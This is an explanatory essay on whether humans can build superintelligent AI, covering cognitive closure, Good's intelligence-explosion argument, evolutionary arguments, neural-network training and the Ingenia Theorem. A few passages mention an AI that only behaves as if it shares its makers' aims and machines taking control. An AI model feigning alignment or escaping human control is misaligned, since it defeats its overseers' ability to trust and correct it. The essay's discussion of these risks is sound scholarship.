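# Whether building superintelligent AI is beyond human ability, and what follows for the case for building it

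## What it means for a problem to be beyond human capacity

A superintelligence is an AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking that matters. Nobody has built one, though some of the world's largest companies are trying, and people have argued for decades about whether it can be done. Some think human minds and institutions cannot handle creating a superintelligence, or at least creating one safely. Others reply that nobody knows how hard a problem is until somebody has solved it. The two sides often misunderstand each other because "cannot handle" has several meanings, and it is easy to switch between them without noticing.

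In 1997, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including social skills and general wisdom. LessWrong's *Superintelligence*, a reference page on an online forum, still uses this definition. A program that beats everyone at Go but can do nothing else does not qualify. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, sets a stricter test. Under it, a superintelligence would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spent ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and would finish perhaps ten times sooner.

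Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a lesser milestone than superintelligence. It means an AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people can do, but definitions differ on how well. Genewein and colleagues mean the level of a median human, while the physicist Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, means that of top experts. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, the company's president said he thought AGI was here, and the head of the chipmaker Nvidia said it had arrived. Neither offered a definition or a test, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026), and no generally accepted test exists. AGI is hard to define partly because an AI's breadth is separate from its level of ability. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, notes that a pocket calculator is superhuman but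 narrow, and that the first large language models were general but barely articulate. An announcement that AGI has arrived therefore does not settle whether anyone can build a superintelligence.

Developers train these systems rather than write them line by line. As Aguirre describes it, they start with a neural network, a mathematical structure containing billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, and choose a score for how well it does some task, such as predicting the next word of a text. A training program works out which small changes to the numbers would improve the score, makes them, and repeats this a huge number of times. Nobody decides what the final numbers should be or can tell from reading them what the system will do.

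Alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue what its makers or users intend, is hard. Aguirre breaks the job into working out what people want, getting the system to act on it consistently, and getting it to care about those wants instead of merely behaving as if it did. He compares a system that only behaves as if it cares to an employee who follows every order without any commitment to the firm. To an outsider, that employee normally looks the same as a loyal one.

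### Four grades of "beyond us"

Some problems are impossible to solve, however clever the solver. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing proved, in effect, that no general procedure can work out for every computer program whether it will eventually stop or run forever. If someone had such a procedure, she could write a program that applies it to the program's own code and then does the opposite of the answer, for example by stopping if the answer is "runs forever". The answer would always be wrong, so the procedure cannot exist. This proof doesn't depend on how intelligent anyone is, so a superintelligence would face the same limit. But the proof rules out only a single procedure that works for all programs, and programmers settle the question for particular programs every day.

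Saying that a problem is beyond any one unaided mind is a much weaker claim. No single person could design and build an airliner from scratch, yet manufacturers deliver them routinely. Training AI is a more extreme example. Aguirre puts the arithmetic needed to train a leading model of early 2025 at 10<sup>25</sup> to 10<sup>26</sup> operations. If everyone on Earth did one calculation every five seconds without a break, they would need around a billion years. Companies regularly do it with computers. The fact that a task is beyond any individual, or even the whole species working by hand, is therefore very little evidence that it is beyond people who have machines.

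It is harder to establish that a problem is beyond people working together with all their tools and institutions. A clear example from mathematics is computing the permanent of a matrix, here a square grid of numbers. Each way of picking one entry from every row, with no two in the same column, gives a product when the picks are multiplied together, and the permanent is the sum of all these products. The determinant, which is taught in school and university algebra, is the same sum except that half the terms carry a minus sign. Those signs make it far easier to compute. A laptop can find the determinant of a 100-by-100 grid in a moment, while the standard exact method for the permanent needs roughly 10<sup>32</sup> steps, which would take a machine doing a billion billion steps a second millions of years. Computer scientists call such a problem intractable, meaning that it is solvable in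 principle, but the time or computing power it needs grows too fast for large cases to be solved in practice.

Without a proof, the claim that people cannot solve a problem is mostly a record of what they have tried. The permanent is unusual because it now has a proof. In November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each proved that no efficient method built from arithmetic operations can compute it in general (Root.cz, *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP*, 2026). Most problems that people call intractable have no such proof. The best-known question in the area, P versus NP, asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. It was still publicly open at the end of that month, when *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) discussed what an answer might do to encryption. Apparent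 limits are also sometimes overcome. The fast Fourier transform, a method for splitting a signal into its frequencies, had been the standard for more than sixty years when OpenAI published an algorithm that needs fewer steps, in the same week as the proofs about the permanent.

Genewein and colleagues at DeepMind note that better technology makes people more capable, so the limit of human ability keeps moving. In the extreme case, people could match a superintelligence at anything by building one and asking it. The team avoids this problem by limiting the experts to 2010 technology. Anyone who calls a problem too hard for humanity similarly has to say which tools humanity gets to use.

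Finally, people may be able to solve a problem, but not in the time available. A forecast of tomorrow's weather is useless if it takes a week to compute, even if it is accurate. Missing the deadline can do as much harm as never finding a solution. A delay or a faster method helps researchers who are short of time, but a delay only postpones failure if nobody could ever solve the problem.

### Three claims about superintelligence

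Pessimists about human ability have made at least three claims, and much confusion comes from treating evidence for one as evidence for another.

- **The building claim:** humans cannot create a superintelligence at all.
- **The safety claim:** humans could create a superintelligence but cannot make it safe with their present abilities.
- **The institutions claim:** the limit lies in how people organise, judge and coordinate, whatever individual minds could do.

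Nobody can consistently hold both the building claim and the safety claim, because the safety claim assumes that humans can build superintelligence, which the building claim denies. Someone who thinks superintelligence is impossible may still believe that researchers can align all the systems they will ever build and that governments can regulate them.

Aguirre, for example, accepts the safety claim and rejects the building claim. He thinks companies could reach AGI within years and go on to something far beyond it, and that people could not control a system they can neither understand nor predict. He also thinks many of the dangers would remain even if alignment were completely solved, because somebody would still have to decide what obedient machines are for, and a few firms or governments might use them to take power or fight wars. Even so, he wants governments to cap the computation that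 goes into AI, and he thinks they could enforce the cap because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips.

The institutions claim can also hold on its own, because institutions can fail at a problem that individuals understand. It is easy to see that a fleet cannot go on catching fish faster than they breed, but competing fleets have repeatedly overfished because a boat that holds back leaves its share to the others. Similarly, one laboratory might know how to make a superintelligence safe while a rival skips the precautions to get there first.

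Each claim also has stronger and weaker versions, depending on how hard its defender takes the problem to be. The claim that no mind of any kind could align a superintelligence needs a proof like Turing's. A weaker claim is that researchers will not manage it before the first superintelligence arrives. Defending that only requires comparing progress on alignment with progress towards superintelligence, and it could be true even if the problem turned out to be fairly ordinary. The safety claim refers to "present abilities", which puts it nearer the weaker end, because better tools, more time or cleverer people might change the answer.

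### Good's argument, and two cases for superintelligence

The modern dispute goes back to I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking. Turing had suggested in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that people should expect them to take control (Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*), and Good proposed a mechanism by which this could happen.

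*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can. That machine could design a better one still, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever had to make. People would therefore have to build only the first machine that designs machines better than they do, not the vastly superior mind at the end of the process.

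Even if a machine can design a better one, we don't know how far the process would go, because the improvement might be small or the next one might take ten times the effort. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) had already considered that machine intelligence might have a ceiling. He thought this unlikely, and added that any ceiling might last only until specially bred human geniuses worked on the problem. Genewein and colleagues describe a similar uncertainty about whether AI's help with research will outpace the growing effort that each further advance requires. In the summer of 2026, according to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, Bostrom saw only the "first stirrings" of AI improving itself and said that current systems still could not keep learning on the job.

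Good's dates were wrong. He guessed 1978 in the 1962 essay, and in 1965 he thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built before the end of the century. These errors count against his forecasting but weaken his argument only slightly, because it includes no dates.

The 1965 paper contains two cases for superintelligence. Good's conclusion is a prediction that people will probably build the machine, while his opening sentence is a recommendation: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." "The case for superintelligence" can refer to either, and a person can accept one without the other. Aguirre thinks superintelligence is coming if companies continue as they are, and wants governments to stop it. Someone else might want a machine that cures every disease but doubt that anyone will ever build one.

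Good attached conditions to the recommendation. He thought the machine might be worth a million times as much as the economist John Maynard Keynes, but remarked that "the sign is uncertain", meaning that its value might be hugely negative. He also said the machine would be the last necessary invention only if it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good (1959), in the lecture *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, had been blunter about what is now called the alignment problem. He said that the outcome could be Utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

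The three claims bear on the two cases quite differently.

| | The case that it will come | The case that it should be built |
|---|---|---|
| **Building claim** | Undercuts it | Makes it pointless, though the attempt may yield useful lesser systems |
| **Safety claim** | Leaves it standing | Weakens it, because the benefits depend on a machine that does what people intend |
| **Institutions claim** | Mostly leaves it standing, since people who cannot coordinate may also fail to stop | Weakens it, unless bad institutions are themselves a reason to want the help |

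Some enthusiasts base their case on the last cell. They argue that if people cannot solve their most serious problems, they need something cleverer that can. The safety claim poses a difficulty for this argument, because aligning the machine may be another problem that people cannot solve.

Only the building claim, if true, would defeat both cases at once. Good's argument implies that the claim's defenders must show that people cannot build even the first machine that is better at design than they are, not just that no human could design a superintelligence directly. Nor is it enough to show that a superintelligence would be incomprehensible to its makers, as philosophers who believe in cognitive closure (the idea that a mind's makeup can prevent it from ever grasping the answer to some question) might suspect. Good observed in 1959 that engineers might copy the structure of a brain without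 understanding it, and developers who train neural networks already build things that they do not understand.

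## The claim that human minds cannot build a greater mind

The philosophical argument that humans cannot build a greater mind starts from how the brain evolved. Natural selection shaped the human brain to keep people alive long enough to raise children, which doesn't require being able to understand everything. Other animals clearly have limits on what they can understand. A dog, for example, will never follow a proof about prime numbers, however well someone explains it. If humans have limits of the same kind, they might be unable to understand how intelligence works, and in that case they could not design a superintelligence.

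### Cognitive closure

The philosopher Colin McGinn gave this idea its standard definition in his 1989 paper *Can We Solve the Mind—Body Problem?*. A type of mind is cognitively closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to grasp that property or understand that theory. A monkey can grasp things that a rat cannot, and a person can grasp things that a monkey cannot, such as what an electron is. Electrons exist even though monkeys cannot grasp them, so McGinn saw no reason to assume that people can grasp everything real. He suggested that we could be like five-year-olds trying to understand relativity when we face some questions.

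A mind is closed to a problem when it cannot form the concepts needed to solve it. McGinn imagines a mind in which every idea is a copy of something it has perceived. It could never form the concept of an atom, so the physical world would always puzzle it, although it might notice that something needed explaining. Greater size, speed or memory would not help. Similarly, McGinn thinks that our descendants, even with far larger frontal lobes, would still fail at the problems we cannot solve if they formed concepts as we do.

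McGinn is concerned with how the brain produces consciousness. People can study consciousness by looking inward, but that shows them only their experiences, not how those experiences depend on the brain. They can also study the brain from outside, but then they observe only things laid out in space, and the theories they infer from those observations concern more things of the same sort. McGinn concludes that people cannot grasp the property that connects the brain to consciousness, although the property is natural. He leaves open whether a very different mind could grasp it, as people can do arithmetic that armadillos cannot, or whether no possible mind could.

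The linguist Noam Chomsky draws a more general line between problems, which people can in principle solve, and mysteries, which they cannot. In *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding* (2014), he calls the existence of mysteries a truism of biology. The genes that make a human embryo grow arms also prevent it from growing wings, and he expects the inheritance that gives a mind its abilities to limit them in the same way. Rats never learn to run a maze in which the correct turns follow the prime numbers, however much they are trained, because they lack the concept. A mystery for people might be a simple problem for a differently built intelligence. *Chomsky's Problem/Mystery Distinction* (2021) explains the division through his analogy between science and language. Children pick up human languages easily because their minds are prepared for that kind of language, and a "science-forming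 faculty" might likewise suit some true theories and shut out others.

An old saying expresses a similar conclusion without any biology: if the brain were simple enough for us to understand, we would be too simple to understand it. The economist Friedrich Hayek made the argument more carefully in *The Sensory Order* (1952). He argued that minds explain things by sorting them into classes, and that anything that sorts must be more complex than the things it sorts, so a mind can never fully explain itself. If so, a mind would be even less able to explain one greater than itself.

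The claim is weaker than it sounds, because it depends on the idea that understanding a thing means holding every detail of it in one head. Hayek himself accepted that people could understand the principle on which a mind works. A short set of instructions can also produce something complex. The human genome has about three billion letters, which fit in less than a gigabyte, while an adult brain has something like a hundred trillion connections. Growth and learning supply most of the detail, so whoever writes the instructions doesn't have to specify it.

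### Whether intelligence lies in the gap

Cognitive closure supports the building claim only with the help of two further premises. The full argument goes like this:

1. Human minds are closed to some things.
2. The workings of a mind greater than ours are among those things.
3. Nobody can build something without grasping how it works.
4. So people cannot build a mind greater than their own.

McGinn and Chomsky argue for only the first of the three premises. Some version of that premise is probably true.

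McGinn's reasoning even counts a little against the second premise. He argues that science cannot explain consciousness because nobody can observe it in a brain, and theories that start from physical observations explain only physical events. But designing an engine or winning a lawsuit is physical behavior that anyone can observe. A machine that did all such things much better than the best people would be a superintelligence whether or not it was conscious, and McGinn gives no reason to think that science could not explain its behavior.

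Chomsky gives the building claim more support. He agrees with Descartes that ordinary speech is endlessly new and suits the situation without being caused by it. Descartes thought that no machine could duplicate this ability, and Chomsky suspects that people may never be able to explain it. Since he wrote, developers have built programs that converse about almost anything. He could fairly reply that these programs don't explain how people talk. If so, however, engineers have produced something very like the ability while it remains unexplained, which counts against the third premise.

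The physicist David Deutsch goes further and rejects the first premise. He calls people "universal explainers" (quoted in *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism*), meaning that anyone who can create explanations can in principle explain anything. He told Scientific American that the laws of physics are the only obstacle to new knowledge that cannot be overcome (Horgan, *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*). He argues that all thinking is computation, and he applies this argument directly to AGI in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (Deutsch, 2019). A computer with a certain basic set of operations can imitate any other computer, so a human brain can think anything that an AGI can. The only differences would be in speed and memory, and technology can make up for both.

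Chomsky replied to an earlier statement of Deutsch's view by saying that something can be infinite and still have limits. English contains infinitely many sentences, but none of them is Greek. That is a good answer to someone who argues only that progress need never stop, but Deutsch's appeal to computation is stronger, because a universal computer can run every program, not just infinitely many. The real gap in his argument is that being able to run a program does not mean being able to find it. A laptop can run any program that fits in its memory, including one that proves a famous theorem, but somebody has to supply the program. Similarly, a human mind might be able to follow a theory it could never have come up with.

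"Speed and memory" also covers a great deal. A language model that uses all of its trillion adjustable numbers does about two trillion sums to produce each word or piece of a word. Someone who did one sum every five seconds would need roughly 300,000 years per word, and the sums would teach them nothing about the subject of the sentence. Even if Deutsch is right that no mind can be greater than ours in kind, a mind greater only in speed and memory could easily qualify as a superintelligence by doing in a year what tens of thousands of experts do in ten.

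In *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, Vlerick and Boudry (2017) give a more modest reply to McGinn. They distinguish two meanings of "understand", having a true theory and finding it intuitive. Quantum mechanics predicts the behaviour of particles extremely accurately, yet physicists struggle to picture a particle that is in two places at once. McGinn wants to show that we cannot reach the true theory of consciousness, but according to Vlerick and Boudry his evidence is that the subject bewilders us. The idea that the Earth moves once bewildered people too. An engineer can use a theory that bewilders her as long as its predictions are right.

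Arguments for closure also tend to consider only a single, unaided brain. Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020), in *The end of science?*, think this misses most of what people can do. People use instruments to detect ultraviolet light, which they can't see, and computers to model the Earth's climate, which no one could work out in their head. Probably no single physicist understands every detail of the discovery of the Higgs boson (a particle detected in 2012), but physicists collectively do. Boudry and colleagues imagine alien anthropologists visiting Earth 40,000 years ago. The aliens might have concluded that people would never understand curved space-time, because human brains had evolved among slow, medium-sized objects. Human biology has hardly changed since then, but people now understand curved space-time well enough to correct the clocks on navigation satellites.

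From this, Boudry and colleagues conclude that the burden of proof is on the pessimists, who must show that no combination of tools, including tools not yet invented, would bring people closer to answering a question. This is an effective reply to someone who claims to know that people cannot understand intelligence, but it doesn't show that they can. The aliens' mistake is also a hand-picked example, since nobody can list the true theories that people have failed to think of. Boudry and colleagues accept that some parts of reality may stay out of reach, but they expect people to find each further step harder as they near any limit, rather than to be stopped abruptly.

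### Building without understanding

The third premise, that nobody can build what they do not understand, is false as a general rule. People brewed beer for thousands of years before anyone knew that yeast was alive. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of mines in 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot published a theory of how engines turn heat into work. Doctors gave patients aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane discovered how it relieves pain. Chomsky himself remarks that people lack the mental equipment that ants and bees use to navigate, but can sometimes match them by using instruments.

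Parents who know nothing about neurons regularly have children cleverer than themselves. This example is relevant even though parents only start a process they did not invent, because the question is whether people can get a mind out of a process they do not understand.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this "competence without comprehension". In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017) he describes termites that build tall, elaborate mounds although no termite has a plan of the mound or knows what it is for. Dennett liked to cite a critic of Darwin who complained in 1868 that, on Darwin's theory, one could make a perfect and beautiful machine without knowing how to make it. He thought the critic had understood the theory very well and was wrong only to find it absurd. Dennett saw the same idea in Turing's work on computers, which do arithmetic faultlessly without knowing what a number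 is.

The brewer does need a way of telling good beer from bad. She can then vary the recipe and keep whatever tastes better, and after enough rounds she'll have good beer without needing a theory. A more defensible third premise would therefore be that nobody can build something unless they, or the process they use, can detect progress towards it. The building claim would then depend on whether there is any usable sign that one mind is better than another, and whether small improvements lead all the way to a mind greater than ours.

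### The evolutionary argument

Natural selection matters more here than beer or steam engines because one of the things it produced was the human mind. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses this to argue that AI is achievable. In outline:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence mechanically, without a miracle.
2. If evolution could do that, human engineers can probably do it too, and before long.
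3. So there will be human-level AI, unless something stops the work.

Few scientists would dispute the first premise. People who reject it usually think that intelligence depends on a soul, or that no computer can reproduce the relevant physics of the brain.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise. In its favour, engineers are free of several limits on evolution. Evolution had no foresight and could use only the materials of living cells, and each of our ancestors had to survive and breed. Engineers can plan, borrow from other fields and scrap a design that half works. They can also use far more power. A brain runs on about 20 watts, while a large data centre uses millions of times as much.

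One objection is that evolution had billions of years and a whole planet to experiment on. *Evolutionary argument for human-level AI* reports an estimate from Shulman and Bostrom's *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012) that computers would need more than another century of Moore's law to match the computing power of the entire evolution of intelligence. Under Moore's law, the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years, so a century brings 50 doublings, a factor of roughly a million billion. But nobody is likely to repeat evolution's whole search. Much of it went into immune systems, feathers and other things that an AI doesn't need, and engineers can study the brain for ideas.

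Shulman and Bostrom also discuss a subtler problem. Anyone who looks back at their own evolution will see that it produced intelligence, however unlikely that was. Suppose that the universe has 10<sup>22</sup> suitable planets and that intelligence evolves on only one in every 10<sup>20</sup>. It will then evolve on about a hundred planets, and the inhabitants of each will see that evolution succeeded on theirs. They would see the same thing if intelligence evolved on every second planet. We therefore can't tell from our own history whether evolving intelligence is easy or extremely hard. If it took a freak accident, engineers who copied evolution's methods might never succeed.

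How much this weakens Chalmers's premise depends on how people should reason from their own existence, which is disputed. On one view, a person should think of herself as a random pick from all the observers who actually exist. In both versions of the example, every possible pick lives on a planet where intelligence evolved, so she learns nothing about how hard that was. On the other view, her existence is evidence for theories that predict more observers. There will be vastly more observers if intelligence evolves easily, so her existence suggests that it does. This would largely restore support for Chalmers's premise, but the same reasoning makes any theory that predicts a trillion times as many observers a trillion times more credible before any astronomical evidence is considered.

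Other animals provide evidence that depends less on this dispute. People could ask the question only if their own ancestors had become intelligent, but octopuses, crows and elephants could have stayed stupid without affecting us. Yet all of them became fairly clever, starting from a common ancestor that resembled a flatworm. Shulman gives three possible explanations in a set of slides on the subject. Human-level intelligence may be relatively easy to evolve. Crow-level intelligence may be easy and the rest of the way very hard. Or an earlier lucky accident may have given the common ancestor a type of brain that was unusually easy to extend.

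An evolutionary step may be so improbable that it would normally take far longer than a planet has. On the few planets where such a step happens anyway, it is as likely to come late in the available time as early, so the wait is usually long. The human line split from the chimpanzees' only six or seven million years ago, which is a short time compared with the well over three billion years that Earth has had life. This suggests that the last stretch of evolution toward human intelligence was not so hard. But one could also measure the wait from when the first animal became as clever as a crow, and nobody knows when that was.

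Deutsch argues separately that the last step, from an ape's mind to a human one, is small. In a 2012 essay, which the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in abridged form, he observes that people can create explanations and apes cannot, so the information needed for this ability must lie in the relatively few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. He thinks only a single idea may be missing, though it would have to be one of the best ever. His argument limits how long the answer can be but not how hard it is to find, just as a short password can be very hard to guess. It also leaves out the earlier steps, since nobody knows how to build a chimpanzee's mind either.

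The selection effect therefore leaves real doubt about whether Chalmers's second premise is true. But it doesn't support the idea that building a mind requires understanding one, because evolution produced human intelligence without any understanding, however unlikely that was.

Evolution has produced intelligence only up to the human level, but the claim concerns minds greater than ours. Chalmers argues that human thinking is very unlikely to be close to the physical limits on speed and intelligence, so there should be plenty of room above it. Human brains are limited by the size of the birth canal and by how slowly neurons signal, and computers don't have these limits.

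### Training as a search

Training a neural network resembles evolution in that nobody designs the finished product, but it is a much better search method. Mutations are random, and natural selection filters them only after they occur, whereas a training program calculates which way to adjust each of the network's billions of numbers before changing them all at once.

Some AI systems already outperform their makers at specific tasks. DeepMind trained AlphaGo on thousands of human games of Go and combined it with a method for searching ahead through possible moves. In 2016 it beat the champion Lee Sedol. DeepMind then generalised the algorithm into AlphaZero, which also mastered chess and shogi (Japanese chess). AlphaZero's developers could not have beaten it. They did not write its strategy, but they knew how it learned and could check who had won. If a mind could not produce anything better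 at thinking than itself, this should have been impossible even for a board game.

A defender of the building claim can reply that Go is a special case because the rules settle who has won. A superintelligence would have to be better than the best people at nearly every kind of thinking that matters, and much of that thinking has no such clear test. It can take decades to find out whether a political judgement was wise. AI systems have since found mathematical proofs that people had sought for decades, which answers the objection that networks that learn from human writing might only imitate it. But a computer can check a proof, and it is still uncertain how far training can go where results can't be scored reliably. That uncertainty is a better defence of the building claim than the philosophy of concepts.

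Deutsch thought that training would not lead to AGI. He argued that a mind that creates explanations has to choose its own aims and that no test can specify its output in advance, so developers would have to give up training programs to meet testable objectives. In 2012 he held that philosophical progress had to come first, and that nobody was any better at programming an AGI than Turing would have been. He is sure that AGI is possible, but he agrees with the pessimists that its builders must first understand what thinking is. The record since then is against him. Developers made almost no progress on that philosophy and kept training systems to meet testable objectives, yet the systems went from struggling with simple conversation to doing original mathematics. He can still say that none of them is a person in his sense, but a superintelligence does not have to be a person.

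Deutsch also considered letting an AGI evolve in a simulated world. He objected that this would probably create vast suffering on the way and might produce a society that never changed, but he did not say that it couldn't work.

### An advance too hard for anyone

One version of the building claim, which has come up on internet forums, doesn't depend on a theory of concepts. Most people never make a technological advance, and a few advances have needed someone exceptional. Others may well be slightly too hard for any human who will ever live. If AGI requires one of these, people will never build it, even though it is possible in theory. A milder version is that AGI is hard enough that some other technology will wreck civilisation before anyone builds it.

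Some advances are plausibly beyond human ability, but it is hard to show that AGI requires one. There are several routes to AGI, including training neural networks, copying the brain and artificial evolution, and the advance would have to be necessary for all of them. It would also have to be impossible to break into smaller steps, since most technology that looks superhuman is the work of many people who each added something manageable.

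AI researchers have so far overcome the obstacles they met. *But aren't there big obstacles to reaching superintelligence?*, a web page that accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives several examples. For decades programs struggled to tell a picture of a cat from a picture of a car, until the network AlexNet far outperformed earlier programs in 2012. An AI program beat a top human player at Go in 2016, and in 2020 GPT-3 could translate, answer questions and write passable news articles. According to the page, AI was still bad in July 2025 at tasks that needed long-term memory and consistent planning, such as playing the video game Pokémon. By late 2026 AI systems were often finishing software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more. Still, Yudkowsky and Soares describe the field as "flying blind" and say it is unclear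 whether any real obstacle remains.

Their list has a weakness similar to that of the evolutionary argument. Researchers would have a record of success right up until they met an impassable obstacle, so that record can't rule one out. Still, people have repeatedly mistaken passable obstacles for deep ones, which should make anyone hesitate before declaring the next one final.

Calling the problem "too hard for any human who will ever live" also assumes that humans must take every step, which is no longer true. As of late 2026, AI systems write most of the code at the leading laboratories and do a growing share of their research. Good's argument requires a machine that is better than people at designing machines, but AI can help well before that. An AI that is worse overall than the best researchers may still try thousands of variations they would never have time for, and one of those may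 be the missing step.

The share of code written by AI is a limited measure of how much AI contributes to research. Research also includes deciding which experiments are worth running and noticing when a result is wrong. A laboratory in which AI writes nearly all the code could still depend on a few people for nearly all its ideas. When code becomes easier to produce, people also ask for code that nobody would have bothered to write before, which raises AI's share without advancing the research much.

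Having AI do a large share of the work also doesn't mean a proportional gain in speed. If AI does 90% of a project instantly and people do the other 10% at their old pace, the project takes a tenth of the time, and no improvement in the AI's part can make it faster. At 99%, the project takes a hundredth of the time. If the part left to people includes a step that no human can take, the project never finishes, however small that part is. The building claim therefore depends on whether AI can take over the hardest steps, which a count of lines of code doesn't measure.

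A gradual slowdown is harder to rule out than an absolute limit. Boudry and colleagues support this picture by quoting Max Planck, a founder of quantum mechanics, who thought that every advance in science makes the next one more difficult. Progress towards superintelligence could slow in this way even if no single step was beyond people. Whether it does will depend on whether the work gets harder faster than AI adds to the effort. If AI's help keeps pace, people could build a superintelligent mind without ever understanding it.

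## Attempted proofs that human-level AI cannot be built

Several critics of AI have tried to prove that nobody can build even a human-level system. A sound proof would settle whether superintelligent AI can be built, regardless of how much engineers understand, and no later progress could overturn it. Two attempts are detailed enough to check. One uses the theory of computation to argue that no training method could produce human-like behaviour in a reasonable time. The other starts from the physics of complex systems, such as brains and the weather, and concludes that no program can do what such systems do.

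### Five kinds of limit

Sceptics often say that a machine can't do something without saying what would stop it. The computer scientist Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, sorts their arguments into five kinds, with human-level use of language as the test case:

1. **Uncomputable:** no program could do it, however long it ran. The physicist Roger Penrose argued this about human thought from Gödel's theorems, which show that formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leave some questions undecided if they are consistent.
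2. **Intractable:** a program could do it, but would take far too long. The philosopher Jerry Fodor suspected this of working out which of our many beliefs a new event affects.
3. **Unlearnable:** a fast program exists, but training cannot find it from a feasible amount of data.
4. **Beyond the system's capacity:** a language model cannot hold the program it would need. A model that only counts which word tends to follow the last few, for example, cannot add numbers of any length.
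5. **A category error:** using language isn't computation at all, so no program really does it.

Guerzhoy finds that a surprising number of arguments against the possibility of human-level AI are about learnability, even when they seem to be making a stronger claim. A large enough neural network can represent a very wide range of mechanisms, so the doubt is usually about whether training would find the right one.

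Without a proof, a doubt that human-level AI can be built is a forecast, and forecasts can be wrong. In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller found that the language model GPT-2 failed to complete "Three plus five equals" and argued that no system trained only on text could do this task. GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, could do such sums the same year.

### Learning to behave like a human

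Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, offer a proof of unlearnability. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI from examples of human behaviour. They make her job easier than any real engineer's by giving her data without errors and letting her use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. They also grant that human thinking is a form of computation, so the program she wants exists and she only has to find it.

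Each of her examples pairs a situation *s* with something that a person might do in it. A situation is a string of *n* zeros and ones, so *n* measures how complicated situations can be. *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B<sub>s</sub>* is the set of those that a person might show in situation *s*. The "AI-by-Learning" problem is to find a program *A*, no longer than some fixed length *K*, for which

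Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B<sub>s</sub>*] ≥ |*B<sub>s</sub>*| / |*B*| + ε(*n*)

The left side is the probability that the program does something human-like in a randomly drawn situation. The fraction on the right is the probability of doing so by picking behaviours at random. If there are 1,000 possible behaviours and a person might show 10 of them, random picking works 1% of the time. The program has to beat random picking by a margin ε(*n*), which can be tiny but must stay above 1/*n<sup>d</sup>* for some fixed *d* when *n* is large. Dr. Ingenia's method can also fail on most attempts, provided its chance of success doesn't shrink too fast as *n* grows.

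Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no method can meet even this low standard in a reasonable time as *n* grows. They get there through an artificial problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver receives examples in which a string *x* of *n* binary digits comes with a single digit *y*, along with a promise that one of two things is true:

- An efficient program of at most a given size *k* predicts *y* from *x* every time.
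- No program of that size is right with a probability above 1/2 + 1/2<sup>*n*<sup>1−δ</sup></sup>, where δ is a constant between 0 and 1.

If *n* is 10,000 and δ is one half, the second case allows an advantage over a coin toss of only 1/2<sup>100</sup>, far too small to notice. The task is to say which case is true. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is NP-hard, even though the cases are so different that it looks easy. This means that a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, but this is an assumption, closely related to the open question of P versus NP.

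Now suppose that Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method that solved AI-by-Learning. Anyone could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance as well:

1. Treat each *x* as a situation and each *y* as the behaviour that goes with it. There are two possible behaviours and one is right, so blind picking works half the time.
2. Run the learning method many times, since any one run may fail. If it succeeds once in a hundred runs, a thousand runs will almost certainly include a success.
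3. Test each resulting program on fresh examples and keep the most accurate.
4. If that program clearly beats a coin toss, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise answer that none does.

If a perfect program exists, the method will find one that beats chance, and if no program beats chance, it can't find one. The answer is therefore almost always right, and every step is quick. This would be a fast solution to a problem that supposedly has none, so no such learning method can exist. Van Rooij and colleagues call this result the Ingenia Theorem.

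They therefore expect any AI that companies build in the next few decades to be a "decoy", which impresses people in casual use but behaves unlike a person in an enormous number of situations. They argue that learning language, reasoning and perception separately would not help, because anyone who could efficiently learn the parts and join them would have solved the whole problem. They also consider the real task at least as hard as Dr. Ingenia's, because real engineers have worse data than she does.

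### Which data the proof covers

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found that the source of the examples changes partway through the argument. At first they are examples of human behaviour, but in the reduction they can come from any process that a computer can sample efficiently, including the peculiar ones in Perfect-vs-Chance. The appendix to the original paper accordingly assumes a method that learns "regardless of the distribution". Dr. Ingenia only needs a method that works on data about people. If that method doesn't work on the data in Perfect-vs-Chance, there is no contradiction and the proof fails.

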